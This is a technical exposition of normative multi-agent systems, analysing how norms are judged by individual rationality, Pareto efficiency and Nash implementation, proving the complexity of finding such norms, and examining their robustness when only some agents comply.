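### Three standards for a norm

Ågotnes and colleagues judge norms by three standards from game theory.

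A norm is *individually rational* if every agent is strictly better off when all comply than with no norm, that is, if δᵢ(K, η) > 0 for every agent i.

A norm is *Pareto efficient* if no other norm makes every agent better off. The usual definition in economics is stricter, and counts an outcome as inefficient if some alternative makes even one agent better off and none worse off. In his 2012 lecture, Ågotnes introduces the topic in the usual way, by asking whether some agents could gain without anyone losing, but then gives the definition in which every agent has to gain.

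A non-empty norm is a *Nash implementation* if full compliance is a Nash equilibrium of its game. For every agent i, this means

uᵢ(K † η) ≥ uᵢ(K † (η ↾ (A \ {i})))

The left side is agent i's utility if all agents comply, and the right side is its utility if all except i comply. The definition leaves out the empty norm because nobody can break it. Checking a given norm takes two utility calculations per agent, which take polynomial time, although finding a norm that passes may take far longer.

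The next table applies these standards to the eight non-empty norms. Each entry in the second and third columns gives the agent's payoff if both comply, followed by its payoff if it alone defects.

| Norm | Agent 1: comply / defect alone | Agent 2: comply / defect alone | Individually rational | Pareto efficient (2007 definition) | Pareto efficient (usual definition) | Nash implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
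| η₁ | 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| η₂ | 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| η₃ | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 | **yes** | yes | yes | **no** |
| η₄ | 1 / 0 | −4 / −4 | no | no | no | yes |
| η₅ | −4 / −4 | 1 / 0 | no | no | no | yes |
| η₆ | −4 / −4 | 3 / 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| η₇ | 3 / 3 | −4 / −4 | no | yes | no | yes |
| η₈ | −4 / −4 | −4 / −4 | no | no | no | yes |

Turn-taking is the only norm that benefits both agents, and it is also the only one that is not a Nash implementation. The norm η₈, which requires whoever has the resource to keep it, is a Nash implementation even though it reduces both agents' utility to 0.

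The two definitions of Pareto efficiency disagree about η₆ and η₇, which give the resource permanently to one agent. Under η₆, the utilities are 0 and 7. If the designer dropped agent 2's duty to keep the resource, η₁ would remain, with utilities of 4 and 7. Agent 1 would gain and agent 2 would lose nothing, so η₆ is inefficient by the usual definition. By the 2007 definition it is efficient, because agent 2 cannot do better than 7 under any norm. The same comparison between η₇ and η₂ rules out η₇. (With the utilities of 8 that the 2007 paper prints for η₆ and η₇, both norms would be efficient by either definition.)

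### Why a harmful norm can be stable

An agent that is indifferent does not upset a Nash equilibrium. If agent 1 alone defects from η₈, agent 2 may still start with the resource and never release it, so agent 1 still has utility 0. The same is true of agent 2. Here is the full game:

| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 complies** | −4, −4 | 1, −4 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | −4, 1 | 0, 0 |

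Under η₈, complying is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other agent defects. Agent 1 secures goal 5 by binding itself to keep the resource, because it may now reach a point from which it is certain to keep the resource forever. This harms agent 2, who can no longer be sure of even a chance to get the resource. Each agent therefore has reason to comply, although both would gain if both defected. The reverse holds for turn-taking under η₃, where each agent has reason to defect although both would gain if both complied.

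Ågotnes and colleagues comment that under a Nash implementation there is "a positive incentive for all to comply", but their definition ensures only that nobody has an incentive to defect alone. In the example, most of the agents bound by a stable norm would do equally well whether they complied or defected alone. They also describe individual rationality as a necessary condition for expecting everyone to respect a norm, but in the game, full compliance is an equilibrium for seven norms that are not individually rational.

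A stricter definition could require that every agent the norm restricts would lose by defecting alone. Only η₄ and η₅ meet this requirement. Each restricts one agent by obliging it to keep the resource, and reduces the other agent's utility to 0. The stricter definition would make predictions of compliance more reliable, but it would not select better norms.

The choice of the best-goal rule does not explain the result either. With a lexicographic ranking, η₁ and η₂ are no longer Nash implementations, because the agent who must hand over the resource prefers to keep goal 3. The stable norms are then exactly η₄ to η₈, the five under which one agent ends up with the resource permanently.

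A designer might instead require both stability and a minimum benefit. *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) defines a stable law as one that guarantees each agent a threshold payoff as long as the other obeys, and under which no agent can guarantee itself more by deviating. In *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2006), agents likewise accept a norm only if it is stable and serves what they want. If the threshold in the resource example is the utility of 4 that each agent has without a norm, only η₁ and η₂ are stable and meet it. Each benefits one agent and leaves the utility of the other, which does all the complying, unchanged. If both agents must gain, no norm qualifies, and the designer would have to change the payoffs, for example with a sanction for keeping the resource.

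In *Robust Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008) acknowledge that for some objectives, no norm both achieves the objective and makes compliance rational. They add that even where such a norm exists, a large open system will probably contain agents that act irrationally.

### More than one equilibrium

In a Nash implementation, full compliance is an equilibrium of the game, but there may be others. Under η₁, agent 1 gets 0 whether it complies or not, and agent 2 has nothing to comply with, so all four combinations of choices are equilibria. Knowing that η₁ is a Nash implementation therefore gives a designer little reason to expect agent 1 to hand over the resource.

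Bulling and Dastani, in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, use a stricter definition, under which a set of norms succeeds only if every equilibrium leads to the behaviour the designer wants. If the designer wants obedience in the compliance game, again only η₄ and η₅ meet this standard. *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes two tasks for a designer, using norms to create an equilibrium with the desired behaviour and using them to eliminate the equilibria that lack it.

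Allowing agents to deviate together also changes the result for η₈. If both agents defected at once, each would go from −4 to 0, so this norm would fail a test that considered coalitions. η₆ and η₇ would not fail it, because the agent who gets the resource permanently has no reason to join the other in defecting.

### One decision, made in advance

Ågotnes and colleagues place the decision at design time, before an agent enters the system, and Ågotnes's lecture describes it as a commitment to comply always. The timing matters in the resource example. Suppose agent 1 starts with the resource and only then decides about turn-taking. If it defects, its utility is 7 whatever agent 2 does. If it complies, its utility is 6 if agent 2 also complies and 4 if agent 2 does not. Complying alone did not lower agent 1's utility when it did not know who would start with the resource, but now it would lower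 it by three levels of its hierarchy. Agents that can reconsider once the system is running may therefore abandon a norm that they had good reason to accept beforehand, and the model includes no way to enforce their commitment.

Bulling and Dastani let each agent choose a strategy that names an action for every state, so it can follow a rule in one state and break it in another. Together, the agents' strategies produce a single history, and each agent judges that history by the highest-ranked goal it satisfies. But the agents choose their strategies at the outset, and the strategies depend only on the current state, so an agent can't respond to an earlier breach. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre use games with ordered moves, so an agent can take earlier moves into account.

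### All or nothing

An agent in the compliance game accepts all of its prohibitions or none. This makes no difference in the resource example, because each agent acts in only one state and has at most one prohibition. But a warehouse robot might stay out of the loading bay and still ignore a ban on charging at night. If an agent with m prohibitions could choose which to respect, it would have 2ᵐ strategies instead of two, and a designer checking for an equilibrium might have to compare full compliance with 2ᵐ − 1 ways of breaking the norm. A norm that is stable in the original game could then be unstable, since an agent may gain by breaking one rule even if it would lose by breaking them all.

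Another limitation is that each agent's prohibitions are the same whatever the others do. Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak (2014), in *Playing with Norms*, object that many norms require coordination. In their example of a jazz trio, the pianist, bassist and drummer must each play their own instrument if the other two are playing theirs, and stay idle if either of the others is idle. A fixed list of forbidden actions cannot express this rule, because whether the pianist may play depends on the other two. Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak concede that their own notion of compliance is "very simple" and binary. As a next step, they suggest degrees of compliance, with a group rewarded more the easier it makes it for everyone else to follow the norm.

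Some rules apply to a group rather than to any one member. Knobbout and Dastani give the example of two trains at opposite ends of a tunnel that has room for only one. One rule forbids them to enter at the same time. Only the two trains together can break it, so neither can tell from its own action whether it has complied. A second rule forbids train 2 to wait while train 1 has not yet gone through. If train 2 obeys, train 1 can wait and so ensure that both get through safely, but train 2 cannot ensure this because it must go and train 1 may go too. Knobbout and Dastani distinguish seven kinds of compliance, including obedience by every member of a group, obedience by at least one member at each point, and obedience to the rules that address the group as a whole.

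The single option D also makes no distinction between an agent that breaks a rule for its own gain and one that breaks it because the rule is bad. Slavkovik and colleagues propose that a system should observe what an agent did, then assess the type of disobedience, and only then decide how to respond. Some breaches, though not a troll's, would count as a sign that the rule needs reform.

### Knowing what the others want

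A designer needs to know every agent's goal hierarchy to find out whether a norm is a Nash implementation. An individual agent can work out from its own goals alone whether compliance is best for it if the others comply, but it needs to know their goals to judge whether they will.

Tennenholtz avoids part of this problem by having agents compare worst cases. Each agent assumes that the other will obey the law and chooses the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff against the moves the law permits. His results hold even if each agent knows only its own payoffs and which actions are open to the others. His example is contractors, such as software companies, that promise a client a certain number of goals and get paid for what they can guarantee. Worst-case reasoning also makes some permissive laws more stable than strict ones. A deviation may help an agent against one move by the other but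 hurt it against another, so a law that permits both moves can deter it. Tennenholtz proves that some games have a stable law even though no rule that prescribes a single joint action is stable in them. Turn-taking would still fail, because if agent 2 is sure to comply, agent 1 can guarantee itself 3 by defecting and only 2 by complying.

Bulling and Dastani consider a designer who is uncertain about the agents' preferences. The designer has a set of possible preference profiles, each giving preferences for all the agents, and needs norms that work for every profile in the set. In a small example, two agents each show heads or tails, and the designer wants them to show the same side. Under one of two possible profiles, both agents want to show different sides, and they do so in both equilibria. With a norm that carries a sanction, the agents show the same side in every equilibrium under either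 profile.

Agents may not know the norms either. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024), agents infer which rules are in force from one another's behaviour, and incur an internal penalty for breaking a rule they believe applies. A set of norms is stable once the agents' beliefs have converged on it. Compliance comes from experience and shared belief, whereas Ågotnes and colleagues derive it from one calculation about a norm that everyone knows.

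### Repetition

Agents play the compliance game only once, so an agent that defects need not worry that others will treat it differently later. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* models encounters that repeat without limit. In each round, a randomly selected group of agents plays the same game, much as cars keep meeting at intersections and must decide whether to go or yield. An agent can then base its future compliance on its past experience.

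In the resource example, repetition helps only if the whole system restarts from time to time. Within a single run, only the agent who has the resource can act, so if agent 1 keeps it forever, agent 2 can never retaliate. Over many runs, agent 2 could comply until agent 1 first broke the rule and then stop complying. By breaking the rule, agent 1 would get utility 7 in one run and 4 in each later run, instead of 6 in every run. A ranking of goals does not determine whether the one-time gain outweighs the later losses.

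In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017), each agent always obeys its own set of norms, which may differ from other agents' norms, so no agent decides whether to comply. A norm's fitness is the average payoff an agent can expect from using it in different roles against agents with other norms. The aim is to find an evolutionarily stable norm for each kind of encounter, meaning one that a small group of agents with a different norm cannot displace. Averages require payoffs that measure amounts, so this method cannot use the goal levels from 0 to 8 as they stand.

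## How hard it is to find a norm that agents will accept

A person can compare the nine norms of the resource example by hand, but not the norms of a larger system. Ågotnes and colleagues show that a computer can quickly check whether agents would accept a proposed norm, but that deciding whether such a norm exists is NP-complete.

### Checking a proposed norm

A norm η is individually rational if uᵢ(K † η) > uᵢ(K) for every agent i, and it is a Nash implementation if uᵢ(K † η) ≥ uᵢ(K † (η ↾ (A \ {i}))) for every i. To find an agent's utility, a computer checks the CTL formulas for its goals from the top down and stops at the first that holds. If each agent has k goals above ⊤, this takes at most k checks per utility, so testing either condition for n agents takes at most 2nk checks, or 32 in the resource example.

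Each check takes time proportional to m · l, where m is the number of transitions and l is the length of the formula, as Jamroga recounts in *Easy Yet Hard*. The computer starts with the smallest parts of the formula and works up to the whole, recording the states in which each part is true. For E□p₁, it starts with all the states where p₁ is true, then repeatedly removes any state that has no transition to a state still in the set. Under η₁ this set starts as {s}. The only transition from s leads to t, so the computer removes s, and E□p₁ is true in no state.

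Suppose ten agents have ten goals each, each goal is 20 symbols long, and the graph has 10,000 transitions. Testing a norm for stability then takes at most 200 checks of roughly 200,000 steps each, or 40 million steps in total. An ordinary computer can do that in about a second.

### Finding an individually rational norm

**Theorem.** Deciding whether a system has an individually rational norm is NP-complete, even for systems with one agent.

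The problem is in NP because the norm is a short proof of a "yes" answer. The norm is a list of transitions from the graph, and the computer can check it using the method above.

To prove that the problem is NP-hard, Ågotnes and colleagues translate propositional satisfiability (SAT) into it. For each formula φ, they build a one-agent system that has an individually rational norm if and only if some choice of values for the variables makes φ true.

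The system is a star with s₀, the only starting state, at its centre. Each variable xᵢ has two outer states, labelled t(xᵢ) for "true" and f(xᵢ) for "false", and an arc leads from s₀ to each. Every outer state has a single outgoing arc, say a loop back to itself, which no norm may forbid, so a norm can only forbid arcs out of s₀.

The agent has one goal above ⊤, which combines three conditions:

1. E○(t(xᵢ) ∨ f(xᵢ)) for every i: at least one of the two arcs for each variable is open.
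2. ¬(E○t(xᵢ) ∧ E○f(xᵢ)) for every i: at least one of the two arcs for each variable is closed.
3. φ\*, which is φ with E○t(xᵢ) in place of each xᵢ.

Conditions 1 and 2 together force the norm to close exactly one arc of each pair, and the open arc gives the variable's value. The proof printed in 2007 swaps the roles of the two conditions, but the result still holds.

**Proof.** Without a norm, both arcs of every pair are open, so condition 2 fails and the agent has utility 0. A norm is therefore individually rational if and only if it makes the goal true.

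Suppose some choice of values makes φ true. Let the norm close the arc to f(xᵢ) if xᵢ is true, and the arc to t(xᵢ) if xᵢ is false. The centre keeps k exits, so this is a legitimate norm. One arc of each pair is open, and E○t(xᵢ) is true exactly when xᵢ is, so φ\* is also true.

Conversely, suppose that an individually rational norm exists. It leaves exactly one arc of each pair open. Let xᵢ be true if the open arc leads to t(xᵢ), and false otherwise. Each xᵢ then has the same value as E○t(xᵢ), so φ is true because φ\* is true.

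The star has 2k + 1 states, and the goal is not much longer than φ, so a computer can write both down in polynomial time. ∎

Take φ = (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ ¬x₁. The star has four arcs out of s₀ and fifteen norms, one for each non-empty set of arcs left open. The third condition becomes (E○t(x₁) ∨ E○t(x₂)) ∧ ¬E○t(x₁). Four norms leave exactly one arc of each pair open:

| Open arcs lead to | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ ∨ x₂ | ¬x₁ | Agent's utility |
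|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t(x₁) and t(x₂) | true | true | true | false | 0 |
| t(x₁) and f(x₂) | true | false | true | false | 0 |
| f(x₁) and t(x₂) | false | true | true | true | **1** |
| f(x₁) and f(x₂) | false | false | false | true | 0 |

The only individually rational norm closes the arcs to t(x₁) and f(x₂). If we add "∧ ¬x₂" to φ, no choice of values makes the formula true, and no individually rational norm exists.

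Finding an acceptable norm is hard even in this system, which has one agent with only one goal above ⊤. The number of possible norms grows exponentially, and whether one prohibition helps may depend on all the others. The difficulty cannot come from conflict between agents or from ranking many goals, and a lone agent that gains from a norm has no reason to break it. A designer who ignores what the agents want and only tries to make one formula true faces the same difficulty.

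The problem remains NP-complete even when goals are very short. The goal in this proof contains a whole SAT problem and looks like nothing a real agent would want, but simpler goals are also hard. In a parcel network, for example, the state can be the junction where a parcel now is, and a norm can limit where each junction may send parcels. Parcels enter at one of two points, and those that reach a depot stay there. Agent 1 wants parcels that enter at point 1 to be certain to reach depot 1, and agent 2 wants the same for point 2 and depot 2. Agent 1's goal is ¬in₁ ∨ A◇out₁, and agent 2's has the same form. Each entrance also has an exit to a dead end, so neither goal holds without a norm.

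A norm that sets where a junction sends parcels cannot depend on where they came from. Parcels for different depots must therefore follow routes that share no junction. Deciding whether a network of one-way links contains two such routes is a well-known NP-complete problem.

These short goals are also universal, so additional prohibitions can never make them false. The designer therefore needs to consider only norms that leave one exit from each junction, but there may still be exponentially many. The problem becomes trivial if any agent has only existential goals, because no norm can make that agent better off, and so no norm is individually rational.

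### Recognising a Pareto efficient norm

**Theorem.** Deciding whether a given norm is Pareto efficient is coNP-complete, even for systems with one agent.

To prove that a norm is inefficient, it is enough to give another norm that makes every agent better off. Checking this requires computing two utilities per agent. To show that testing efficiency is hard, Ågotnes and colleagues consider the empty norm, which is inefficient exactly when some norm makes every agent better off than having no norm. Such a norm is individually rational by definition, so a fast test for efficiency would also be a fast test for whether an individually rational norm exists.

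The proof uses the paper's own definition of efficiency, but the result also holds for the usual, stricter one, because a counterexample is just as easy to check and the two definitions are the same for a single agent.

In the resource example, one comparison with turn-taking shows that η₈ is inefficient, but to show that turn-taking is efficient, we have to check that no other norm makes every agent better off. A designer who wants a norm that is both efficient and a Nash implementation must therefore ask whether there is a norm such that, for every other norm, some agent fails to gain. This question has the Σ2p form.

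### Finding a Nash implementation

**Theorem.** Deciding whether a system has a Nash implementation is NP-complete, even for systems with two agents.

The problem is in NP for the same reason as before. The star with its single goal is not enough to prove NP-hardness. If φ is unsatisfiable, the agent has utility 0 under every norm and gains nothing by defecting, so every non-empty norm would be a Nash implementation, although none achieves anything. Ågotnes and colleagues solve this by adding a middle goal that an agent loses as soon as the norm restricts it.

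The construction consists of two stars in a row. From s₀, agent 1 moves to one of 2k states labelled t(xᵢ) or f(xᵢ). These all lead to a single state h, from which agent 2 moves to one of 2k further states with the same labels. Only s₀ and h have more than one outgoing arc, so a norm can only close agent 1's arcs out of s₀ and agent 2's arcs out of h.

| Level | Agent 1's goal | Agent 2's goal |
|---|---|---|
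| 2 | For each variable, s₀ and h have the same single arc open, and the resulting values make φ true | The same |
| 1 | Every arc out of s₀ is open | Every arc out of h is open |
| 0 | ⊤ | ⊤ |

The formula for the top goal uses an abbreviation for "both agents have set xᵢ to true":

Tᵢ = E○(t(xᵢ) ∧ E○(E○t(xᵢ) ∧ A○¬f(xᵢ)))

This means that agent 1 can move to t(xᵢ), and that agent 2 can then move from h to t(xᵢ) but not to f(xᵢ). Fᵢ is the same formula with t and f exchanged. The top goal requires Tᵢ ∨ Fᵢ, ¬(Tᵢ ∧ Fᵢ) and ¬(E○t(xᵢ) ∧ E○f(xᵢ)) for every i. It also requires φ with Tᵢ in place of each xᵢ. Without a norm, every arc is open and both agents have utility 1.

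**Proof.** Suppose some choice of values makes φ true. At both s₀ and h, let the norm close the arc to f(xᵢ) for each true variable xᵢ and the arc to t(xᵢ) for each false one. If both agents comply, both have utility 2. If agent 1 alone defects, all arcs out of s₀ are open again, the top goal fails, and agent 1's utility drops to 1. If agent 2 alone defects, the arcs out of h no longer determine a value, and agent 2's utility drops to 1. Neither gains by defecting, so the norm is a Nash implementation.

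Now suppose that φ is unsatisfiable. No norm can achieve the top goal, because the values it records would make φ true. Any non-empty norm closes at least one arc. If it closes an arc out of s₀, agent 1 has utility 0 when it complies and 1 when it defects. If it closes an arc out of h, the same is true of agent 2. Either way, some agent gains by defecting, so no Nash implementation exists. ∎

For φ = (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ ¬x₁, the norm closes the arcs to t(x₁) and f(x₂) at both s₀ and h. Its compliance game has these payoffs, measured as changes from the utility of 1 that each agent has without a norm:

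| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 complies** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Neither agent can exploit the other, and both prefer mutual compliance to every other outcome. But mutual defection is an equilibrium too, because an agent that complies alone loses its middle goal and gets nothing in return. So even if a designer solves the NP-complete problem, the agents may not comply.

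As with individual rationality, the problem is hard even when no agents are in conflict, since the proof needs only one agent. It uses the single star. The agent's first goal is "every arc out of s₀ is open", and its second is the three conditions of the earlier proof. The agent has utility 1 without a norm, and any prohibition makes the first goal fail. It therefore prefers to defect unless the norm satisfies the second goal, which a norm can do exactly if φ is satisfiable.

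### Stability together with an objective

A Nash implementation may be useless to the designer. For instance, a norm that forbids a transition in a state the system can never reach is a Nash implementation because it changes no agent's utility, but it has no effect on the system's behaviour.

In his 2012 lecture, Ågotnes asks the more practical question of whether the designer can achieve a given objective, written as a formula, through a Nash implementation. In the resource example, suppose the objective is A□(A◇p₁ ∧ A◇p₂), which says that at every point, each agent will eventually get the resource again. The designer cannot achieve this through a Nash implementation, because only turn-taking achieves it and turn-taking is not stable. The designer can achieve A□A◇p₂, which requires this only for agent 2, because η₁ and η₆ both achieve it and are stable.

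Ågotnes states without proof that this problem is NP-complete, but the proof is short. A proposed norm is easy to check, because the objective adds only one formula to the utility calculations. The problem is NP-hard even when the agents have no goals above ⊤. Every non-empty norm is then a Nash implementation, so we only need to decide whether one of them achieves the objective. If the system is the star and the objective is the three conditions, this is again SAT.

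Checking stability is easy here because each agent has only one way to deviate. *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* considers a setting in which a restriction may apply many times and the designer may have to pay each time. Deciding whether norms can create an equilibrium with the desired behaviour is then 2EXPTIME-complete. Solving such problems can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the input size n, like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

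### Goals in richer languages

CTL cannot express some goals that an agent might have, such as E□◇pᵢ, "on at least one path, agent i gets the resource again and again". Goal 2 of the resource example, E□E◇pᵢ, is weaker because it requires only a path on which the agent always has a chance of getting the resource. CTL\* can express both.

With CTL\* goals, computing a single utility is already PSPACE-complete, so checking a norm is no longer easy. Ågotnes and colleagues write that "it seems" that all three of their problems then become PSPACE-complete. The problems are in PSPACE because a computer can check the norms one by one, reusing the same memory.

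For the lower bound, we can reduce CTL\* model checking to finding an individually rational norm. We add a new starting state with one arc to the old start and one to a dead end. The agent's only goal is that the arc to the dead end is closed, every other reachable arc is open, and the formula holds from the old start. An individually rational norm then exists if and only if the original system satisfies the formula.

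In terms of these classes, finding a norm is then no harder than checking one. But known algorithms for CTL\* take time that is exponential in the length of the formula and only linear in the size of the graph, so a computer can still check short CTL\* goals on a large graph.

Goals in ATL, the logic of what groups can bring about, require much less computation. Jamroga reports that checking an ATL formula also takes time proportional to m · l, so finding a norm for agents with such goals remains in NP. But the number of transitions can be very large when agents move simultaneously. If ten robots have four actions each, a state has 4¹⁰ combinations of actions, or more than a million. If we measure the input by its states and agents instead of its transitions, checking an ATL formula can no longer be done in polynomial time, unless P equals NP.

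*Big, but not unruly* (2014) identifies a kind of system, the anonymous game structure, in which norms remain tractable despite this growth. The next state in such a system depends only on how many agents choose each action, not on which agents choose it. For the ten robots, this leaves 286 cases per state.

### Systems described by rules

All the results so far measure difficulty against the size of the full graph, not the size of the shorter description that an engineer would write. Ågotnes gives an example of such a description in an earlier lecture of the same series, where two trains share a tunnel and a controller sets a light for each. Each train is away, waiting or in the tunnel, and each light is red or green, so there are 36 possible states. The description has one short module for each train and one for the controller, listing what each can do and when. With ten trains and ten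 lights, the description would be about five times as long, but there would be more than 60 million states.

A norm can also have a short description. The rule "if the east light is red, the east train may not enter" applies in 6 of the 36 states, and in about ten million states of the larger system. A second rule lets the controller show green to a train only if that train is waiting and the other is not. The two rules together prevent a crash, but neither is enough alone. Under the first rule alone, the controller may give both trains a green light, and under the second alone, trains may ignore a correct signal.

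*On the Logic of Normative Systems* (Ågotnes et al.) introduces Normative Temporal Logic (NTL) for reasoning about norms. NTL replaces the operators A ("on every path") and E ("on some path") of Computation Tree Logic (CTL) with O_η and P_η, which cover only the paths that comply with a norm η. O_η□¬crash means no crash occurs on any path that complies with η, and P_η◇crash means a crash occurs on at least one such path. For the empty norm, O and P are the same as A and E. A formula can include several norms, so NTL can be used to compare them.

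The table gives the complexity of checking an NTL formula for each kind of input. When the norms are not given, the problem is to decide whether some choice of norms would make the formula true.

| | Norms given | Norms to be found |
|---|---|---|
| **States listed one by one** | P-complete | NP-complete |
| **System described through modules** | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-hard |

The first row shows the same gap between checking a norm and finding one as the theorems above. In the second row, both tasks are harder relative to the length of the input. With this kind of description, even deciding whether two norms forbid the same transitions is PSPACE-complete.

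Chess on an n × n board shows why finding a norm can be so hard here. Its rules have a short description but allow an enormous number of positions. Suppose a norm forbids all but one of White's moves in each position and leaves Black's moves unrestricted. Such a norm is a complete strategy for White, and it achieves "White wins on every path" exactly if the strategy always wins. Deciding whether White has a winning strategy is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time method can exist, whether or not P equals NP. *A temporal logic of normative systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2009), a longer treatment, again gives only a lower bound for the hardest NTL problem and leaves its exact difficulty open.

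But a norm that amounts to a chess strategy may be far too long to write down. Designers and agents need norms that they can read, and limiting the length also makes the search easier. A computer can check every norm up to a given length, reusing the same memory for each, so the search stays within PSPACE. This may be why Ågotnes's lecture lists the plain problem of achieving an objective as PSPACE-complete for systems described through modules. The same method finds individually rational norms and Nash implementations of limited length, since checking one takes only a series of CTL checks.

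The graph for ten trains is the same size however briefly we describe it, so a shorter description does not make the system harder to analyse. It changes only the input against which we measure the time. Jamroga shows that the same checking problem can fall into quite different complexity classes depending on how we measure the input. He concludes that a single complexity result is often not enough to show how hard a problem is, and that researchers also need to test their tools in practice.

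### What worst-case hardness means for a designer

If P ≠ NP, which is still unproved, a designer facing an NP-complete problem cannot have a method that is both fast and correct for every system. According to Aaronson, in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a similar statement about algebraic computation that researchers have regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

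The theorems do not show that finding a norm is hard for a particular designer's system. SAT is the best evidence of this. *Towards Solving NP-Complete and Other Hard Problems Efficiently in Practice* (2026) notes that modern SAT solvers can handle some problems with millions of variables, and many with tens of thousands. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) describes how people now commonly solve other problems by translating them into SAT.

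A designer can use a SAT solver to look for a norm, because every problem in NP translates into SAT. One variable for each transition records whether the norm forbids it. Other variables record which parts of each goal are true in which states, with one set for full compliance and one for each agent defecting alone. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, the designer can read a Nash implementation from them. The size of the graph may be a greater obstacle than NP-completeness. A forty-state system may be easy to solve despite having more than 10¹⁹ norms, while checking even one norm on a graph with billions of states may take too long.

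Solvers still fail on some fairly small problems. *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints* (2025) reports tests of Kissat, which won all the main tracks of the 2024 solver competition, on random formulas near the point where they are hardest. These formulas were challenging even when they were much smaller than the practical problems that solvers handle. Nobody can yet reliably predict whether a given system will produce easy or hard instances, so a designer has to run a solver to find out.

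A designer can settle for an approximate answer to some problems. Shi and Naumov, whose model leaves out what the agents want, show how to quickly find a law that bans at most n times as many actions as necessary, where n is the number of agents. Stability is harder to approximate. Goal levels only rank outcomes, so we cannot call a norm "almost stable" just because an agent gains only one level by defecting.

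Because checking a norm is easier than finding one, agents that do not trust the designer can check a proposed norm themselves. Each agent needs at most 2k checks to verify that it would not gain by being the only one to defect. But if the designer reports that no acceptable norm exists, no short proof is known that would let the agents confirm this, and they may have to repeat the search.

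## When only some agents comply

Agents may break a norm by accident or irrationally, even when following it is in their interest. Sanctions only partly solve this problem. Ågotnes and colleagues point out that violations can be hard to detect and penalties hard to impose in an Internet-like system that crosses national borders. A designer therefore also needs to know how much disobedience a norm can withstand. A norm η is effective for an objective φ if K † η satisfies φ, meaning that φ holds when everyone complies. It is robust to the extent that φ still holds in K † (η ↾ C), the system in which only a group C complies.

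### Four people in a computer room

The main example of Ågotnes and colleagues is a conference with one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Four agents use them:

| Agent | Needs at the same time |
|---|---|
| a | the printer and a PC |
| b | the printer and a scanner |
| c | a scanner and a PC |
| d | a scanner |

The agents take turns in the order a, b, c, d, starting with everything free. Some ground rules always hold. An agent takes only what it needs, one item per turn and one of each kind, and never passes up a free item that it needs. It keeps what it has until its set is complete. (The formal rules as printed omit this last condition. Without it, an agent could put down one item each time it picked up another and never have a full set.)

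The one duty the norm adds is that an agent with a full set must put everything down at its next turn. The objective is for every agent to get its full set again and again, whatever happens.

PCs never run out, because only two agents need one. The conflicts are over the printer, which a and b both need, and the two scanners, which b, c and d need. Both a and b must comply, because if either breaks the norm, it may keep the printer forever, and then the other never gets a full set.

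Compliance by a and b alone is not enough. Suppose a takes a PC, b takes the printer, and c and d take a scanner each. If c and d never release their scanners, b waits forever for one while holding the printer, so a waits forever too. If either c or d complies, one scanner keeps becoming free and b eventually gets it. The objective therefore holds exactly when a, b and at least one of c and d comply.

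### Sufficient and necessary groups

A group C is *sufficient* if its compliance secures the objective no matter who else complies:

for every group C′ that includes C, K † (η ↾ C′) ⊨ φ.

A group C is *necessary* if the objective cannot hold without the compliance of all its members:

for every group C′, if K † (η ↾ C′) ⊨ φ, then C′ includes C.

In the computer room, {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and the group of all four are sufficient, and {a, b} is the largest necessary group. Every sufficient group includes every necessary one. If a system has two sufficient groups with no member in common, such as a main team and a complete backup team, no agent is necessary.

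C may not be sufficient even if the objective holds in K † (η ↾ C). If more agents comply, the system loses more transitions, and this can destroy an objective that requires a certain path to exist. Ågotnes and colleagues illustrate this with the odd objective that it is possible for b to go without a full set forever. It holds if b alone complies, because a can keep the printer. It fails if a and c comply as well, so {b} is not sufficient. A more natural case is a parcel network in which each junction is an agent and the designer wants some route to the depot to stay open. Each junction that obeys a ban on using a link may close another route.

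For a universal objective, one that states only what must hold on all paths, a single check settles sufficiency, because removing transitions can never make such an objective false. Here, an agent is indispensable exactly if the objective fails when everyone except that agent complies, so testing whether a group is necessary takes one check per member.

For universal objectives, the agents that belong to every sufficient group also form a necessary group, as a and b do here. This is not always true for other objectives. In a small system of Ågotnes and colleagues, every sufficient group contains agent a, but {a} is not necessary because the objective also holds if b alone complies. The group {b} is not sufficient because the objective fails if c complies too.

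### The complexity of checking and designing

**Deciding whether a group is sufficient is coNP-complete.** If the answer is no, a larger group whose compliance fails to secure the objective serves as a short proof. Ågotnes and colleagues show that the problem is hard by reducing tautology checking to it, which means deciding whether a propositional formula is true for all values of its variables.

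The system is a chain of forks, one for each variable. At fork i, a helper agent d can take the upper branch, and agent i can take the lower branch, which passes through a state marked xᵢ. The two branches meet at the next fork. The norm forbids moves into the marked states, so E◇xᵢ, meaning that some path reaches xᵢ, is true exactly when agent i defects. Each division of these agents into compliers and defectors therefore gives one assignment of truth values to the variables.

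The objective is Ψ with each xᵢ replaced by E◇xᵢ. The empty group is sufficient if the objective holds no matter which agents comply, which means Ψ is true under every choice. For Ψ = x₁ ∨ x₂, the empty group is not sufficient, because the objective fails if both agents comply.

**Deciding whether a group is necessary is also coNP-complete**, by a proof that uses the same chain. The norm places no restrictions on d, so whether d complies makes no difference. The group {d} is therefore necessary only if no group secures the objective, which happens exactly when Ψ is false under every choice.

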